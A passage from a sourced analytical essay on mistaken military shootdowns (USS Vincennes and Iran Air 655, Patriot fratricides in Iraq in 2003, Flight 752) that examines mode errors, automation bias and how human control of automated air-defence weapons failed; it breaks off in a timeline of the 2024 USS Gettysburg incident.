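| 10.23 | 16 miles, 11,200 feet, climbing | Reports that it is descending reach the captain soon afterwards |
| 10.24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | The crew launches two missiles; several operators later recall an altitude of 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

The military code probably came from a different aircraft. The ship's main computer recorded only one code for Flight 655, and it was a civilian type. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection moved with the airliner, but the area from which the device read transponder codes stayed near the airport until someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. This resembles a mode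 error, because the operator's reading would have been correct if the device had been in the state the operator assumed.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked the airline timetable for the flight and reported that there was none, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight had left 27 minutes late.

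The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer whose own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggested that this sailor might have called out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two on the display. Someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" and thought it meant thousands of feet instead of miles would have believed the aircraft was diving. Three other crew members supported the report, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have concluded this independently.

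The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on an air warfare adviser beside him. The adviser told him as fact that the aircraft was descending, having heard it from a sailor he trusted. He later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." None of the three checked the altitude, though a console in front of Rogers and the adviser displayed it. The large screens that Rogers used couldn't show altitude in real time.

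Automation bias doesn't explain this, since the crew trusted one another over an accurate machine. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on information from the computers of Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis tracked aircraft but, as Crowe pointed out, could not identify their type. Bode and Watts ask that operators be able to question a machine's choices, and here the crew also needed to question one another's.

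Vincennes warned the aircraft by radio, and the crew counted the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. Fogarty's summary counts five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on a civilian one, while Snopes counts four and three. Snopes adds that the crew did not use air traffic control frequencies, on which an airline pilot would have been most likely to respond. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and the controllers to monitor the distress frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. One addressed an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot would have had little reason to answer. The crew also pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft, but airliners normally carry no equipment to detect this.

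Some sailors on USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, recognised the aircraft as a probable passenger flight. The captain of Sides judged it no threat and turned to another contact. These independent assessments could have corrected the mistake on Vincennes, but the released timeline shows no message passing them on.

### The firing sequence

Rogers held fire as the aircraft passed the 20-mile point because the crew had detected none of the radar signals that a fighter might emit. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he authorised firing more than a minute later, when the aircraft was 11 miles away. The delay gave the crew more time to discover their mistake, but in that time the information reaching Rogers got worse.

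According to Fogarty's account for the U.S. Department of Defense, several people took part in the launch. Rogers turned a firing key. The missile system supervisor asked another officer to confirm the order to "take" the target, received a spoken confirmation, and pressed a button marked "FIRING AUTHORIZE". Two missiles left the launcher, and the first reached the airliner 8 miles from the ship. Dividing the sequence among several people should make it hard for one person to fire by accident. But the supervisor asked only about the order, and none of these steps required anyone to check whether the aircraft was climbing.

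A story persists that an officer pressed the wrong keys many times before the missiles would launch. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* attributes a version to the Washington Post in which agitated crew members fumbled the firing sequence "several times", but it gives no exact number and doesn't single out an officer. The released investigation doesn't mention wrong key presses, even though Fogarty's team could reconstruct the button presses at many consoles from its data. The government blacked out parts of the report's account of the final minute, so the story may be true, but its details remain unsupported.

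If the crew did fumble, the sequence protected against the slip, since pressing a wrong key did not launch a missile. It did not protect against the mistake of believing they were under attack, because the crew simply tried again. The fumbling would also have delayed them while the aircraft, flying at about 385 knots, came roughly a mile closer every ten seconds. That delay might have given somebody time to notice the altitude, but it could have led to the crew's deaths if the aircraft had been a real attacker.

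*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes a physical safeguard on more recent Aegis ships, a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the missile launcher when someone turns it to off. USS Gettysburg, whose crew shot down an American fighter in 2024, is one of these more recent ships. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, cites Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* for the switch, but describes it in a fictional story about a destroyer in the South China Sea. In the story, Aegis can fire by itself, but the captain has set it to require an operator's permission and has left the switch off. The crew gets less than five seconds' warning of Chinese missiles, which then destroy the ship.

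Montgomery uses the story to argue that human reactions have become too slow for such attacks. But one story is not evidence of how often a crew would get so little warning, and Stark's crew had far longer and still did not fire. On Vincennes, one of the two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, a setting between full automation and standby. Such a setting can let a weapon prepare itself while leaving the final step to a person, so the crew has less to do if an attack comes.

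### Did the loss of Stark lead to the shootdown?

US officials connected the attack on Stark with the later decision to fire from Vincennes. After the attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which, in Crowe's account, emphasised that captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. Fogarty listed Stark among 16 grounds for the decision to fire, and named the thought of it as one of the human factors involved that morning.

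But there is little evidence that Stark changed this decision. Fogarty's report separately lists what Rogers remembered considering, including the F-14 report, the supposed descent, the unanswered warnings and intelligence about a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. Stark isn't on that list, though the government has blacked out one item. Rogers may well have had Stark in mind, but Fogarty included it among the grounds for firing as his own opinion.

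The rules in force when Stark was hit already made captains responsible for protecting their ships and told them not to absorb a first attack, so the later change also looks smaller by comparison. Crowe wrote that the revision "clarified" captains' authority. Stark's captain had lost his career for failing to defend his ship, so the revision may have mattered more as a signal of what the Navy would punish. This is plausible, but the investigators did not test it.

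More recent events could explain the crew's fears equally well. In April 1988 US and Iranian forces had fought in the same waters, and USS Wainwright had fired at an Iranian fighter that ignored warnings. Iran had since moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Other captains with the same history and rules kept holding fire. The day before the shootdown, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that the ship's crew considered a potential threat. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times.

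Those challenges may have shaped what crews expected. Of them, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, so a crew relying on this experience would have expected a challenged aircraft to be military. Yet more than 1,700 commercial flights passed through one of the region's control centres in a single week. Crews rarely challenged airliners because most were easy to recognise, so they had little practice with those that were hard to recognise.

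### Stress, expectation and Fogarty's critics

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. They called the distortion "scenario fulfillment". They thought that once the petty officer was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made the evidence fit. Everything else he believed gave him a reason to expect a descent, so his error was more than a misjudgment of one number.

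The conditions would have strained any crew. The Vincennes was in combat for the first time, and one of its guns jammed. When the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and equipment fell to the floor. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The crew's later memories were unreliable. One supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but it reached that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck.

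Stress explains the crew's errors better than it explains why nobody caught them. Comments by General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, suggest that the way Rogers had organised the crew helps explain the second failure. Rogers had moved his best air warfare officer to the seat beside him and put someone less experienced in that officer's usual post. In Crist's view, this removed a check on the reports coming from the sailors at the radar consoles. Fogarty found that the petty officer considered the replacement a weak leader and had begun to take charge. The officer beside Rogers also had to handle radio reports about both the gunboats and the aircraft, which left less time to judge either. Rogers could have assigned these jobs differently weeks before the ship came under fire.

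The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought that report was probably not decisive, and argued that the F-14 identification had made little difference either. Without it, Crowe wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, a firing system that was safe by default was used alongside a labelling rule that presumed the aircraft hostile unless someone produced evidence that it was not. By Crowe's reasoning, even a correct reading of its transponder would not have cleared it, because an attacker could use a civilian code.

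Crowe was not a neutral judge of the report. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor. Fogarty himself worked for Central Command, whose forces he was investigating, and he had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorder. John Buche, a State Department official at the time, recalled in the ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that the government was in "full damage-control mode".

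None of this discredits the central finding about altitude. That finding embarrassed the Navy, and it rests on recorded data supported by testimony from USS Sides. The judgements about blame are more open to question. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action, but Crist sent the air warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the information. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the fight with the gunboats and letting an airliner fly into it.

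Fogarty's technical recommendations dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. He asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe suggested that the screens also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A captain in Rogers's position could then have seen the contradiction on the screen he was already watching.

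## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: launchers put in standby

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The unit's launchers had been in standby, a precaution commanders adopted after another Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado ten days earlier. According to Hawley, the officer who took the launchers out of standby meant only to get ready, whereas the captain of the Vincennes meant to fire when he turned his firing key.

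### An automatic mode from a different weapon

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two people run engagements. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an officer there called the tactical director passes orders to them.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot gave its crew only slightly more computer support than its predecessor, the Hawk missile system. Hawley once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode's rules for engaging targets came from, and learned that the company had adapted them from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s, then gave it up under an arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Once an operator gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a weapon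 meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, when commanders would have accepted very high risks.

Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to mislabel an object. Yet its automatic mode gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement, because they could mostly only let the computer proceed or stop it.

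Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in 1984. These studies supported the view that the automatic mode did not suit ordinary air defence because the computer's rules were "brittle", meaning they worked badly in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army left the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army later cut its crews' training and staffed the crews with less experienced people.

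Any precaution that keeps Patriot from firing also has to be judged against the losses that can follow when it fails to stop a missile. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, recounts the Scud strike that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, during the 1991 Gulf War. A timing error in Patriot's software grew the longer the computer ran, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

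### The Tornado

Patriot's assigned job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had no general air defence role, but that batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. About 60 American and allied batteries operated beneath coalition aircraft that flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days.

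In the early hours of 23 March, an RAF Tornado was flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The RAF names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry. In the Patriot van, a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the object's identification transponder and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, and both airmen died instantly.

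The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

Identification failed at both the aircraft and the battery. Coalition aircraft could reply with an encrypted or unencrypted code. The battery could query the encrypted code, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that did not show in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes into the battery's equipment. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though if the transponder had lost all power, it probably could not have replied with either code.

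The crew also had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

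It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the symbol appeared and the time left after the crew finished their checks. The British figure deserves more weight because the board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witnesses from both countries, whereas Hawley mentions the time only in passing. The crew could have radioed the next battery within a minute, but probably not within ten seconds.

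US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command blamed the transponder and found no negligence. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the computer's broad criteria and Patriot's rules of engagement had also contributed. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another such shootdown, because transponders will sometimes fail, and these rules permitted the crew to fire at an aircraft that sent no transponder signal and was on the wrong flight path.

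Pilots were already wary of the Patriots. According to UPI (2003), White wrote in his last email home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns. A few days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt. Ding quotes a pilot saying afterwards that the Patriots had been "locking us up on a regular basis".

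### A second look

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot batteries put their launchers in standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode, but it could not engage anything until somebody brought a launcher back to ready. Hawley infers that commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired.

Putting the launchers in standby was a sensible response to what had happened in Kuwait. The British board believed that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and standby forces a delay. It also kept the automatic mode available for ballistic missiles.

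But standby only gives a crew more time to check, and a crew with a faulty radar track and no other source of information can check twice and see the same thing. Commanders also introduced the arrangement only after 23 March, so nobody could have had more than ten days' experience of it by 2 April, and the crews had trained on routines that did not include it.

### 2 April

Hawley gives the fullest account of how the safeguard failed:

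1. White and another F/A-18 pilot are near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.
2. Patriot equipment shows a ballistic missile where there is none. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar.
3. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director orders: "Bring your launchers to ready."
4. The batteries are in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher is ready, the system fires it at the false track.
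5. Close to its expected target, the missile switches on its own seeker. It finds no ballistic missile, but it does find White's aircraft.

Hawley considered the order "tantamount to an order to engage". The table shows why. The row for an aircraft is inferred from his remark that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

| Engagement mode | Launcher | What the computer reports | Result |
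|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | Ballistic missile | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | Ballistic missile | No launch until an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Standby | Ballistic missile | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | Nothing | No launch until a target appears |
| Automatic | Ready | Aircraft | No automatic launch |
| Automatic | Ready | Ballistic missile | Launch, unless an operator stops it |

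The tactical director made a mode error by acting as though a ready launcher would wait for someone to authorise the shot, as it does in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, with a ballistic missile already on the screen, only the standby setting was still preventing a launch. Hawley says the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

The same order would have been harmless at almost any other time. If no target is on the screen, bringing a launcher to ready has no visible effect, even in automatic mode. A crew could do it every night for a week and reasonably conclude that "ready" means "prepared". The order fires a missile only when the computer has classified something as a target, rightly or wrongly, which is also when the crew is busiest and has the least time to think about modes.

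Putting the launchers in standby delayed the launch. Had they been ready all along, the system would have fired as soon as the track met its criteria, unless somebody stopped it. Standby did not make the computer fire at something it would otherwise have ignored, but it may have done harm in another way. An officer who believes a further approval is coming can put off deciding whether the target is real, and on 2 April there was no further approval.

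### Two accounts of the order

US Central Command gave a different account in a summary released 20 months after White's death. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the summary, one battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which labelled the flight path as a missile's. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Operators at all three places became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

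If the centre meant to launch, standby worked as designed and still did not save White. A person made the decision to fire after having the second look that commanders wanted. That decision was based on wrong information about the target, and only better information could have helped. Explaining the modes to the tactical director would have changed nothing, since a director who wants to fire does not need to know that "ready" also fires.

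By Hawley's account, the director wrongly believed both that a missile was coming and that readying the launchers would not fire at it. Correcting the second belief would have prevented the immediate launch, but a director who still believed a missile was coming could have ordered a launch a few seconds later. How much a better design would have helped depends on whether anybody would have noticed the false track in those seconds.

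Hawley's account of the mechanism is more convincing. He led the Army's later study of the two shootdowns, and his team read documents from the official inquiries and interviewed people who knew Patriot well. He gives the wording of the order and explains why it had that effect. However, he published his account in 2017, in what he calls a mostly personal story. The Central Command summary is official and closer to the event, but The Washington Post's report on it mentions neither standby nor the batteries' mode, and notes that the summary did not explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the inquiry found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, without giving details.

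The two accounts may describe the same order. An investigator who knew that "Bring your launchers to ready" had led to a launch might well have summarised it as an order to launch. That would explain the difference without either account being wrong about the facts, but no published evidence confirms it.

Central Command and Hawley also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command described a real aircraft that was mislabeled, while Hawley described a missile track with no real object behind it. According to Ding, when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". This could reconcile the two accounts. Ding's explanation draws partly on the physicist Theodore Postol, who called his 2004 analysis an informed guess.

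If Ding is right, the agreement between the batteries was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The operators treated the second battery's report as confirmation of the first, but the reports were not independent, because interference between the two radars could have caused both. The second radar may even have helped to create the track. A different kind of sensor, or an air controller who knew where the Navy's aircraft were, could have contradicted the track, but another Patriot was much less likely to.

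### How often Patriot fired at friends

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, according to Hawley's 2007 report. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Ding counts three friendly fire incidents among 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, by including one in which an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot unit. That incident does not belong in a measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

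Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, a far lower rate than the share of engagements that were mistaken. Iraq fired so few missiles, and the coalition flew so many aircraft, that even a very small chance of error per flight made a large share of engagements mistaken. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly aircraft sorties to enemy missiles engaged at about 4,000 to one, and notes that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A crew in those conditions has good reason to doubt a single track that appears without warning, but crews had learned to trust such tracks, on a system set up for heavy missile attacks.

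The board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The board was confident that eight had been intercepted and thought the ninth interception probable. Central Command told Arms Control Today that crews let another six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). Holding fire was therefore normal when the computer predicted a harmless impact. On 2 April, however, the second battery concluded that the missile was heading for its own position.

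### How the Army got there

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about operators' lack of vigilance and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and colleagues spent that summer and autumn on what became the Patriot Vigilance project, reading inquiry documents, interviewing experts and watching crews train.

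The project's causal model starts years before 2003, with what Hawley calls undisciplined automation. Designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified targets, but developers did not fully correct this, and training and procedures did not reflect the warnings. After 1991, Patriot's culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training emphasized routines more than judgment, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. The last link in the model is automation bias, in which operators accepted what the computer showed without checking it enough, but the project did not find that inattentive crews were the main cause.

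This explains why crews believed in a missile that did not exist better than it explains the order to ready the launchers, which involved misunderstanding what a command would do. The model still suggests a connection between the two errors, since a crew that has learned drills by rote may know how to ready a launcher without understanding how that interacts with the engagement mode. Hawley later argued that operators of automated weapons need to know how the computer's rules govern what it does. The tactical director either lacked this knowledge or could not recall it.

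The model is open to hindsight bias because the team worked backwards from the shootdowns. Vane had asked it how the Army reached a point where they were almost inevitable, but the same culture and training also lay behind nine successful engagements. Hindsight is a less likely explanation for the findings because Hawley had raised the main concerns in 1992. An Army specialist on the investigating team told him that his old paper had predicted everything that went wrong with Patriot in the war. The team could also watch similar errors happen in a later test.

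Ding puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. The contractor, Raytheon, worked from requirements fixed in advance and left most testing with users until the system was nearly finished, when it was too late to change the basic design. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they too would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. That is persuasive for the Tornado, whose transponder was silent and whose flight path matched the criteria, but less so for White, if Hawley is right about the order. After a one-sentence briefing on what "ready" did in automatic mode, a tactical director could have held the launchers back while somebody checked.

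The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it already had in exercises. Air defence units did not share information well, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation also suited a barrage of missiles better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley quotes extracts from the classified version in which the board also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

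These recommendations depend on one another. Standby was already a form of operator control, but it left a decision to a tactical director who lacked an accurate picture of the sky and, by Hawley's account, did not correctly understand the controls. A corridor would give a crew reason to doubt a missile track that coincided with friendly traffic, even if the director did not understand the modes.

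### The reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director. Hawley reports that the reason was the director's failure to stop the engagement after the missile had launched. The board thought there was enough evidence at the time to justify an abort. Hawley thought this finding reflected hindsight bias and argued that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged.

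A director who had meant only to prepare the launchers would have been surprised to learn that a missile was in the air. But the launch itself gave no grounds to doubt the track, and a director who still believed that an Iraqi missile was coming would have had every reason to let the interceptor continue. Hawley believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18.

Blaming the failure to abort also drew attention away from the earlier decision, which was not the director's, to run the system in automatic mode with standby as the only barrier to firing. Somebody could have told every battalion, on the day this arrangement took effect, that readying a launcher with a target on the screen would fire it, but it is not known whether anyone did.

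Central Command later decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, The Washington Post reported, so the recommendation was apparently not followed. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

### Other ways to hold fire

The simplest alternative to standby was to put the batteries in semi-automatic mode. The order to ready the launchers would then have done what the tactical director apparently expected, and an operator would still have had to authorise the shot. Hawley objects that ballistic missile engagements need more automation than this mode provides. Commanders who chose it would have accepted a greater risk of missing a real missile, perhaps one carrying the chemical weapons the coalition feared at the time.

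The standby arrangement weakens the objection that there is too little time for a person to approve a shot, because it already relied on people to act. Someone at battalion headquarters had to notice the track, decide to act and give an order, and crews at the batteries had to carry it out. If there was time for all that, there was probably time for someone to approve firing. People can't calculate an interception quickly enough, but they don't need to do that to approve a shot.

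A separate fire command would make use of that difference. The computer would track the missile, choose a launcher and calculate the shot as in automatic mode, but would not fire until an operator gave a command used only for firing. The Vincennes had a gun set up in roughly this way, with "hold fire" on. With such a command, the Patriot launchers could have stayed ready throughout, and nobody would have needed an order whose meaning depended on what was on the screen. An officer can correctly judge whether launchers are ready without considering what the missile will hit, but it is harder to ignore the target when deciding whether to fire at a particular track.

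Neither semi-automatic mode nor a separate command would have helped much if the command centre meant to launch. Operators who were increasingly sure that the track was a missile would have authorised the shot or given the command. The extra step would have added a few seconds, in which the track might have disappeared or an air controller might have called. But a slow or confused crew might also have failed to take that step in time to stop a real missile.

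The third possibility is to leave the modes alone and show people what "ready" will do. A message such as "One target qualifies: launcher will fire when ready" would add almost no delay and would address the error that Hawley describes. It would have to appear at battalion headquarters, where the tactical director gave the order, as well as in the vans where crews carried it out. Alternatively, a rule could require a battery that received the order with a target on its screen to answer "Ready will fire, confirm" and wait. This depends on the battery crew knowing their own mode and being willing to question a senior officer during what looks like an attack. A display is more dependable because it does not need anyone to speak up, but people under pressure overlook displays too, as the crew of the Vincennes did with the altitude.

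The separate fire command seems the best of the three for a unit that expects ballistic missiles among friendly aircraft. It keeps the computer's speed where speed matters and does not rely on anyone remembering the mode. But it would have required new software unless Patriot already had a suitable control, and the commanders had only days. A warning about what "ready" did would have been the quickest improvement, and perhaps the only one they could make without weakening the missile defence.

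### What changed afterwards

The Air Force already had operational control of Patriot units, and its immediate response to White's death was to take away their authority to engage anything, even in self-defence. A battery could fire only if the Air Force specifically authorised that shot. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for this to be practical, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight".

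Patriot launched no more missiles in the campaign, so the rule did protect friendly aircraft from it. Luckily, as Hawley puts it, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at either, so the rule was never tested against one. If an Iraqi missile had come, the restriction might have left soldiers on the ground undefended. The rule did have one clear advantage over standby, because the Air Force controllers had to authorise a particular shot and could not do so by giving an order about launchers. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

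Other changes took longer. The most important, in Hawley's view, was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. Instructors put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews to question the computer's classification of a target. Developers also tried a battalion-level fire coordination centre, loosely modelled on a warship's combat information centre, because the Army had come to doubt that two people in a van could run an engagement safely.

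The results were disappointing at first. Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for a 2006 test of software meant to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq. The unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft. Lost tracks and broken network connections again created the conditions for these errors. Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the new software. The formal request to release the software mostly left out these problems.

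By 2017 Hawley thought training was still too short and still relied on drills. The Army moved people out of the crews before they became proficient. In tests of later software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

Hawley would keep automatic defences. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew that insists on approving every step may be overwhelmed, and trusting the computer too little can then be as dangerous as trusting it too much. He criticises the Army for treating the presence of an operator as a sufficient safeguard, which the undefined requirement for "positive human control" had done little to change. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He has also become unsure what adequate training would be, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours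 and then stepping in correctly within seconds.

The standby arrangement would have satisfied most interpretations of positive human control, because no missile could launch until an officer gave an order. An officer gave the order on 2 April but, if Hawley's account is right, did not know that it would fire a missile.

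## Shootdowns ordered by hand: Flight 752, USS Gettysburg and the Gulf in 2026

The officer who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 may not have meant to fire, but the people who shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020 and an American fighter over the Red Sea in 2024 fired deliberately, believing they were under attack. In both of the later cases, other people knew this belief was wrong, but that information either did not reach the person firing or did not change that person's mind.

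### Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Iranian air defence crews then waited for a counterattack, but the authorities left the airspace over Tehran open to airliners. Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off at 6.12 am. Within three minutes, a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired a missile at it, then another about half a minute later. All 176 people aboard died. For three days, Iran denied shooting the aircraft down.

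The unit was operating a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board gave its explanation in a final report in March 2021. The crew had moved the vehicle and then failed to realign it properly, so every bearing on its display was wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner, which was climbing away from the airport, therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator judged it hostile and tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired, although the unit's rules gave an operator who could not reach the centre no authority to do so.

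Canada, which had many citizens and residents on the flight, appointed a forensic team that reported three months later. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, and it accepted that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat. But it objected to Iran's emphasis on one crew, because senior officials had kept the airspace open while expecting an attack. It also found that the Iranian board had not adequately explained why the launcher was misaligned, why the call failed or why the operator broke the rule. The team could not answer these questions itself because it had no access to the launcher or its crew, and Iran's account is still the only source for the misalignment and the failed call.

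Even if Iran's account is true, the misalignment explains only part of the error. Rotating a radar picture changes a target's apparent position and direction, but not its height, speed or rate of climb. Cruise missiles usually fly low to avoid radar, but this aircraft was climbing steadily, like the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

The Iranian procedure already required the operator to get the centre's permission before firing, but the launcher could fire without it. If the launcher had needed a code from the centre, the operator could not have fired that morning, whatever the display showed. Such an interlock has a serious drawback, because an enemy may begin an attack by cutting communications, which would leave the launcher unable to defend the city.

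Even if the call had gone through, it might not have saved the aircraft. Civil air traffic controllers knew where Flight 752 was, and the centre could have asked them, but the operator would have given the centre a false bearing. Officers who looked there would have found no airliner and might have taken this as evidence that the target was hostile. The misalignment could thus have led both the operator and the centre to misidentify the aircraft. A better question would have been whether any airliner was at that distance from the launcher in any direction.

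The Tor steers its missiles by radio, so a crew that changes its mind may be able to send one off course. There is no sign that this crew tried. The first missile did not bring the airliner down at once, so an operator who believed it was a threat had reason to fire again. The half minute between the launches also gave the crew another chance to call the centre.

### Two returning jets

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea, where US forces were fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had been attacking ships. On the night of 21 December, Gettysburg fired at two of the Truman's own F/A-18 Super Hornets as they came in to land. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet.

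The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times used it to reconstruct the night. The table gives times in UTC, which is three hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 pm | Aircraft take off to strike targets in Yemen |
| About 6 pm to just after 9 pm | Link 16, the data network connecting ships and jets, is down |
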